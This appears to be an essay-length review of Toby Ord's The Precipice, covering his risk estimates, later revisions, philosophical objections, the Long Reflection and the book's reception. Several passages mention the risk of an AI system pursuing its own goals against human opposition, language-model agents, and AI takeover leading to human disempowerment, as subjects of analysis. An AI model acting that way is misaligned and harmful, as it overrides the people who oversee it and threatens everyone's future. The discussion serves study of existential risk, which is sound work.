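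Ord gives numerical estimates because words are too vague, since "a grave risk" could mean anything from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. He wants to convey the right order of magnitude, and does not claim that the evidence in his book compels anyone to accept his numbers. He told Wiblin and colleagues that an estimate of 2 per cent for AI would not differ much from his own 10 per cent, because a little evidence could move somebody from one to the other and the sensible response would be similar. This is a fair defence of using the estimates to decide what deserves attention, but the argument that the period must be short needs more precise estimates.

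### What changed after 2020

In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reconsidered four of the risks. He gave no new probability estimates, because he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had changed by that much.

Ord thinks the risk from climate change has fallen. Emissions are well below the worst path that scientists had modelled, partly because people acted to reduce them. Scientists have also narrowed their estimate of how much warming would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. The likely range used to be 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about a one in six chance of something higher, and is now 2.5 to 4°C. This second change shows that the worst outcomes were less likely all along, not that anyone made the world safer.

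Nuclear risk has risen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers closer to war, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be renewed. Ord thought that stockpiles would probably grow again. His 2020 estimate of the risk was low partly because nobody had shown how the arsenals of the time could cause extinction, and larger arsenals could undermine that reason. Funding for arms control work also collapsed after its largest donor, the MacArthur Foundation, withdrew.

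Ord saw both good and bad developments in pandemic risk. Covid-19 exposed weak institutions and prompted little new spending on defence against future outbreaks, and AI may help malicious people engineer pathogens. But scientists produced several vaccines within a year, when experts had expected it to take at least a couple of years.

His view of AI was also mixed. Companies were racing each other, but governments had begun to take the danger seriously. Ord found some hope in the shift from game-playing agents to language models, which learn a great deal about human values from text and are "not (inherently) agents". Language models did not directly fit the scenario he had emphasised in the book, in which an AI system pursues its own goals against human opposition.

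Ord already expected people to build agents out of language models, and companies have since done so on a large scale. Some of these agents can now complete a day's worth of skilled programming on their own. The scenario in the book therefore fits the AI of 2026 better than it fitted the AI of early 2024, although today's agents still have the knowledge of human values that Ord found encouraging. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), he argued that agents' lower success on longer tasks fits a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. The same calculation applies to a constant risk per century.

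### Existential security

Ord calls the safe way out of the Precipice existential security, a state in which existential risk is very low and stays that way. If the risk were one in a million per century, humanity would last a million centuries on average. A risk that kept falling would be better still, because any constant risk, however small, makes a catastrophe certain eventually. If the risk started at one in six and halved every century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 70 per cent.

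Ord's main reason for optimism is that people cause the greatest risks and can therefore reduce them. He sees no major obstacle to humanity lasting for millions of generations. Five centuries ago there was no global community capable of managing such risks, and today the world is much closer to having one.

Humanity's response to the threat from asteroids is an encouraging precedent. Scientists proposed in 1980 that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, and astronomers have since found about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids between one and ten kilometres across. Ord is not very optimistic that humanity will handle other risks as smoothly, and searching for asteroids was unusually easy because one country could afford it. Covid-19 was a harder test. Ord had expected a clear and present danger to unite people, but concluded in 2024 that the unity had lasted only a few months before old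 political divisions returned.

All this suggests that existential security is possible, but doesn't show that it is likely. In the book, as Aird records, Ord gives humanity about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually fulfilling its potential. He also gives it a five in six chance of getting through the next hundred years, which implies about a 60 per cent chance of success if it does. These estimates are consistent only if the risk per century later falls below one in six.

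### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that a great deal depends on this expected fall in risk. Suppose that the risk is $r$ in every century and that each century humanity survives is worth $v$. The expected value of the future is then

$$V = v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

At one in six, this is only $5v$. Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and leave later risk unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by $fr$. Surviving it is worth $v$ for the century itself plus $V$ for everything afterwards, which comes to $v/r$. The gain is therefore

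$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, and eliminating it is worth one century, whatever the level of risk and however long humanity might have lasted in a safer universe. A higher risk gives people more to prevent, but it shortens the future they would be saving by the same proportion.

Many people who worry about existential risk believe that the risk is high and that reducing it has enormous value. But if the risk is constant, its being high is no reason to think that reducing it is so valuable. For the value to be enormous, the risk must fall a long way, and soon. If it dropped to one in a million after this century, halving a one in six risk now would be worth about 83,000 centuries. If it dropped only to one in a hundred, the gain would be about eight centuries. And if it stayed at one in six for a hundred centuries before dropping to one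 in a million, the gain would be back to about half a century. Thorstad finds it questionable to assume that risk will fall so far so soon.

Ord had already accepted the mathematics in the 2020 interview, where he said that on this model reducing existential risk is important but not overwhelmingly so. He added that some work might also lower the risk in every later century, for instance by improving humanity's ability to understand and manage it. Permanently halving a constant risk would extend humanity's average lifespan from 100 centuries to 200 if the risk were 1 per cent per century, but only from two centuries to four if it were 50 per cent. This reply is therefore strongest for people who think the risk is already low. Ord thinks it is high, so he has to rely mainly on the prospect of existential security.

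### Is this the most influential time?

MacAskill has doubted that ours is the most influential century, and put its existential risk at around 1 per cent. As Ord summarised the argument to Wiblin and colleagues, humanity might last for a million centuries, so before looking at any evidence we should give this one only a one in a million chance of being the most important. The evidence for this century being special is fuzzy, and people may be biased towards believing that it is, so it would be hard to get from one in a million to a substantial probability.

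Ord objects to MacAskill's starting assumption that every century is equally likely to be the most important one. Humanity can go extinct only once, and the century in which it did so would plausibly be the most important. Early extinction would rule out all later centuries, so earlier centuries deserve more of the probability. MacAskill's assumption would also make extinction this century almost impossible to believe before anyone had examined a single risk, which Ord thinks is too strong a conclusion to draw from it.

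Ord gets his own starting estimate from a version of Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has not happened so far. About 5 per cent of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which gives a chance of roughly one in 20. Counting centuries instead of people would give about one in 2,000, so the estimate depends heavily on the unit chosen. Even someone who was 90 per cent confident in MacAskill's approach and only 10 per cent confident in Ord's would estimate the chance at about one in 200.

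Ord concedes that the best objection to his approach is that it gives strange results about the past. Applied naively, it implies that the most influential time almost certainly passed long ago. He suggests that early humans had too little power to affect the long-term future, which would shift some of the probability to later times.

The book's argument depends only on the narrower claim that existential risk is exceptionally high now. A century could be exceptionally dangerous without being the most influential, for example if nobody living in it could reduce the danger.

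## Why the loss would matter, and how the book was received

Ord gives five reasons to worry about a one in six risk of existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would harm the people alive at the time, cut off humanity's future, betray the generations who built the present world, show a failure of character in humanity as a whole, and perhaps remove the only intelligent life in the universe.

### The five grounds

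The most obvious reason the loss would matter is the harm to people alive at the time. In almost any realistic scenario, they would die early and see everything they cared about ruined. Ord told Lucas Perry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, in April 2020 that there could be exceptions. If everyone disappeared painlessly at the end of a natural lifespan, humanity's potential would be gone, but nobody would have had a worse life.

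Of the reasons an existential catastrophe would matter, the loss of the future moves Ord most. The Earth should stay habitable for so long that nearly all the lives, discoveries and just societies there could ever be lie ahead. Ord takes this idea from Parfit, who taught him at Oxford. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much larger than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would prevent all later generations. He guessed that most people would think the reverse.

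Ord also expects later lives to be better. Over the past two centuries lifespans have more than doubled, and most people have learned to read and escaped extreme poverty. He told Perry that he would not be so concerned about losing the future if the trends pointed towards a dreary one.

This argument would be much weaker if lives counted for less merely because they came later, as some economic models assume. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, an event 10,000 years from now would matter about 21,000 times as much as the same event 11,000 years from now. An older brother's life would also matter more than his younger brother's. Ord thinks hardly anyone believes this. He doesn't object to discounting money, which is more useful if you get it sooner.

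In his argument from the past, Ord draws on Edmund Burke's idea of a partnership between generations. About a hundred billion people came before us, and without the knowledge they passed down, nobody today could make even a crude iron shovel. Since we can't return this help to the dead, Ord suggests meeting our obligation to them by helping the next generation. Extinction would also destroy what earlier people made and might have wanted others to keep, including every temple and poem.

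The argument from virtue treats humanity as a single agent with its own character. If humanity is 200,000 years into a typical species' lifespan of a million years, it is like an adolescent, strong enough to get into serious trouble and too impatient to think about the rest of its life. On that scale, a government that plans two elections ahead is like a teenager who plans a few hours ahead.

Ord's argument that the loss would have cosmic significance depends on whether there is intelligent life elsewhere. If there isn't, humanity may be the only part of the universe that could ever understand it or deliberately make the future more just.

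Ord offers five grounds because the usual argument, which multiplies a tiny chance of extinction by something like $10^{30}$ possible future people, persuaded few people. He told Perry that he had always found it "a bit like a trick", similar to a proof that zero equals one whose mistake nobody can find. People from the humanities were alarmed that anyone would make moral decisions that way. A reader who accepts any one of the five grounds has a reason to care, but Ord said in his 2019 talk that he had included only arguments he finds compelling himself.

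### People who may never exist

The New York Review of Books, which reviewed the book in February 2021, calls Ord's case "incomplete." Its reviewer asks why living people should make sacrifices for merely possible people who will never exist without those sacrifices. Nobody would be there to miss the lives that went unlived. Ord admits that he sometimes took comfort in this thought when he was younger.

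His other four grounds answer the objection to different degrees. The harm to people alive today doesn't depend on possible people, and if the risk is anywhere near Ord's estimate, this ground alone could justify the spending he proposes. The world spends less than a thousandth of one per cent of its income on preventing its own destruction, and Ord would raise that to at least what it spends on ice cream, which is more than a hundred times as much. But this ground gives existential catastrophes little special importance, because it makes a war that killed 99 per cent of people almost as bad as one that killed everyone.

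The debt to past generations concerns people who actually lived, but a duty to hand something on may not include a duty to ensure that someone exists to receive it. The appeal to virtue is also incomplete, since gambling with your future is imprudent only if that future is worth having. The appeal to cosmic significance doesn't depend on possible people, because the loss would be to the universe, but many people may not see why the universe needs to be understood. Together, the four grounds give someone who is indifferent to possible lives good reasons to prevent an existential catastrophe, but those reasons are far weaker than the ones Ord derives from the size of the future.

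The reviewer in The New York Review of Books offers a further reason, from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. Scheffler thinks it would be "profoundly depressing" to learn that a supernova would destroy the Earth in a hundred years, even for people who expected to die first, because so many projects, from curing cancer to building fairer institutions, have a point only if others carry on after us. We therefore have a selfish interest in humanity's survival. That interest has limits, since hardly anybody feels that their work is pointless because the Sun will eventually die. The reviewer sees this as an advantage, because it also limits what we owe to the future.

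The reviewer argues that Ord's reasoning sets no such limit. In Thorstad's model, every century is worth the same amount, $V$. If the risk stays at one in six each century, humanity's future is worth $6V$, counting the century of the catastrophe in full. Permanently halving the risk raises this to $12V$, and removing all human-made risk raises it to about $10{,}000V$. The safer humanity becomes, the more it gains from further safety, until people are obliged to spend everything they have on it.

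The arithmetic does not go quite that far. If every generation gave up a share $s$ of its value to hold the risk at $r$, the future would be worth

$$\frac{(1-s)V}{r},$$

which is zero if people give up everything. But the demands could still be enormous. Giving up half the value of every century to remove all human-made risk would raise the total from $6V$ to about $5{,}000V$. And it could be right to ask a single generation to sacrifice everything, because it would lose only $V$, while permanently halving the risk would gain $6V$. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that people must always maximise expected value. It is a smaller one for Ord's actual proposals, which are cheap. His own giving is also mixed: he gives the book's proceeds to organisations that protect the long-term future, and donates from his income to global health.

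### Views that give priority to suffering

Some moral views imply that extinction could be good. According to the "procreation asymmetry", it is bad to create a person whose life will be miserable, but not good to create one whose life will be happy. If humanity survives, a great many people of both kinds will be born. As the reviewer for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains, defenders of the asymmetry can say that the miserable lives count against survival and that the happy ones cannot make up for them. They might therefore favour a peaceful end in which people stopped having children. If they are right, Ord's appeal to prudence also counts against survival. A violent extinction would still be terrible for its victims, though some defenders could argue that the suffering it prevented would outweigh the harm to them.

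The same people would regard a permanent dystopia as one of the worst things that could happen. Moral theories therefore agree more widely about preventing dystopia than about preventing extinction. The Notre Dame reviewer thinks AI accounts for an unusually large share of the risk of dystopia, so someone who cared mainly about suffering would have more reason to work on AI than on asteroids.

Ord has two replies. One is that our descendants might travel through space and relieve the suffering of alien creatures. But nobody knows whether there are any, and many people would object to creating miserable lives now for a small chance of helping others later. His stronger reply is that we might be wrong about ethics. If we survive and later become convinced that the asymmetry is correct, we can still choose a peaceful extinction, but we can't undo extinction if the asymmetry is wrong.

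Survival can also close off options, which weakens this reply. Humanity might become trapped in a terrible future that nobody is free to end. Keeping our options open is still a reason to avoid extinction, but its strength depends on how likely such a trap is. The reviewer suggests that the full calculation might favour survival only by a fairly narrow margin.

Ord plays down this disagreement. He uses the phrase "more extreme approaches" for some theories on which the loss of future generations gives no reason to avoid extinction. In *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*, Aird essentially agrees with Ord that the case for reducing existential risk survives such disputes, but thinks Ord overstates part of the argument. The case does seem to survive for existential risk as a whole, since almost everyone wants to prevent dystopia, but it is harder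 to accept that it survives for extinction alone.

### Whose idea of potential?

Other critics object to the word "potential". Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Ord, and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge, argue in *Democratising Risk* (first published in December 2021) that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. They say researchers who take this approach define existential risk as the loss of vast quantities of value, and decide what is valuable by combining utilitarianism, transhumanism (the hope that technology will transform human beings) and longtermism (the view that protecting the long-term future is a moral priority).

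Most people don't hold these beliefs, which Cremer and Kemp think is a particular problem for a field that claims to speak for humanity. The 2024 version of *Democratising Risk* adds that the approach suits the interests of elites who are helping to create the risks. Cremer and Kemp also warn that people who believe the stakes are this high may take exceptional and dangerous measures to prevent a catastrophe. They want researchers to make room for a plurality of values and the field to become more democratic.

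The philosopher Émile Torres made a related criticism in *Against Longtermism*, a 2021 essay for the magazine *Aeon*. Torres argued that when Ord and other longtermists talk about fulfilling our potential, they mean redesigned human beings spreading through space and creating as much value as possible. Torres feared that belief in such a future could lead people to neglect present suffering or even excuse great harm. A distinction in Torres's *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (2026) helps explain the disagreement. "Terminal extinction" means that our species disappears forever, and "final extinction" means that it also leaves no worthy successors. Replacement by posthumans would be terminal but not final, so Ord need not count it as a catastrophe, though many people would be horrified by it.

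Ord's definition is fairly neutral, but the critics are right that its application is not. The definition doesn't mention space or happiness, and someone could accept it while hoping for a small, pious, agricultural world. Three of his five grounds also have little to do with utilitarianism. However, deciding whether an event has destroyed most of humanity's potential requires comparing possible futures, and that comparison depends on values. Suppose people permanently gave up advanced technology and lived contentedly on Earth. They would have lost nearly everything compared with the galaxy-spanning civilisation Ord describes in his last chapter, though by their own standards they might have lost nothing.

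Another question is whether humanity has a potential to fulfil. Kritika Maheshwari's review, *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, cites the philosopher James Lenman, who doubts that human history has a goal. A child who dies has missed the rest of a normal life, but humanity has no normal lifespan, so if it ended tomorrow, today would turn out to have been its old age. Maheshwari also points out that the futures open to us include horrific ones, which it would be odd to mourn. Ord's remarks to Perry deal with this second problem, since he described humanity's potential as the value of the best futures we could realistically bring about.

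### The long reflection

Ord's main answer to the charge that he has already chosen humanity's future is that he wants to postpone the choice. His three-stage strategy is that humanity should reach existential security, then spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best, and only then try to bring it about. He calls the middle stage the Long Reflection and guesses that it would be worth spending "centuries (or more)" on it before making any major irreversible change. Moral philosophers would have a central role, but people would also need science, economics and political theory to work out which futures are possible.

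*Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post about the idea, quotes the book on how the reflection should end. The aim is a final answer, which might be the moral truth or, if there is none, whatever people would agree on after an ideal process of reflection. If they could not agree even then, they should look for "the best possible conciliation between the remaining perspectives". In an endnote, Ord considers letting groups with different views divide the galaxies between them. He also leaves it to future people to decide whether *Homo sapiens* should change into something else, and told Perry he hoped they would decide deliberately and carefully.

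This is a good answer to the accusation that Ord wants to impose a particular utopia, but a much weaker answer to the demand for democracy. Ord compares the Long Reflection to the Renaissance, and *Reading List Preview* notes that most people alive during the Renaissance took no part in it. People who had reflected for centuries might also lose sympathy with anyone who hadn't, and treat disagreement as a sign of too little thought. In the podcast interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Arden Koehler asked Ord whether the process might end up looking like ordinary politics, and he agreed that current political debate falls far below the standard the process would need. Maheshwari thinks the idea sounds like "an unimaginable utopia" in such a divided world.

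The order of the stages causes more trouble, because humanity would have to make itself safe before deciding what it wanted, and some ways of becoming safe would limit its later choices. A world government with sweeping powers of surveillance might prevent engineered pandemics but also suppress the free discussion on which the Long Reflection depends. *Long reflection*, an entry on the EA Forum, reports the objection that such trade-offs are "pervasive and inescapable", and that treating safety and reflection as separate stages therefore makes little sense. A promise to consult everyone during the Long Reflection also does not settle who should make decisions before it. Cremer and Kemp worry about this earlier period, when a small group of researchers and funders helps decide which dangers count and what measures they justify.

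Ord says that starting the reflection now "would not hurt" but is not the most urgent task. The disagreement about the asymmetry suggests that some of it is urgent, because people need at least a provisional view about extinction and dystopia to decide which risks to reduce first.

### Reviews and influence

The book came out as Covid-19 was spreading around the world. An extract about pandemics was the most-read article on the *Guardian*'s US site on launch day, according to Wiblin and colleagues. The *New Yorker* called it "a book that seems made for the present moment".

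Reviewers generally admired *The Precipice*, including those who rejected parts of its argument. The New York Review of Books praised the clear writing and the often surprising use of probabilities, and found Ord's practical proposals "eminently reasonable". Besides its objections about possible people and excessive sacrifice, it complained that Ord's way of thinking would make people worry relatively less about climate change, which will certainly do great harm, and more about speculative dangers such as rogue AI. It conceded that Ord never says this.

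The Notre Dame reviewer found the book hard to put down and recommended it as the best starting place for philosophers who want to work on the subject. The reviewer's main complaint was that Ord leaves too much philosophy for later. The reviewer wanted earlier progress on the ethics of extinction, on how to estimate unprecedented risks, and on whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit should outweigh a smaller but certain one.

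Maheshwari called the book timely and was most interested in the idea of humanity as a single agent. But she doubted that humanity qualifies as one, since it has no way of making decisions as a group, and suggested asking how it could become one. She also warned that readers might take Ord's comparison with Russian roulette too literally. The gun determines the odds in the game, but Ord's estimate of one in six is a judgement based on limited evidence.

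The book's best-known use by a government was in a speech that Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, gave to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2021. Johnson compared humanity to a sixteen-year-old, on the same assumption of a million-year lifespan, and quoted Ord's remark that it is just old enough to get into serious trouble. Ord had already advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office, according to Fitch's introduction to his interview. Johnson used the analogy to call for action on climate change before that year's climate summit in Glasgow, but Ord ranks climate change far below AI as an existential risk. The speech shows that Ord's picture of humanity as a reckless adolescent had reached the head of a government, but it is poor evidence that ministers had adopted his priorities.

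AI researchers have taken up the definition more directly, though not always accurately. Sienicki and Sienicki use lost potential to judge when permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, while *The Economics of p(doom)* misreports Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction. The difference matters especially for AI, because a takeover that left billions of people alive could count towards Ord's estimate but not towards a forecast of extinction.
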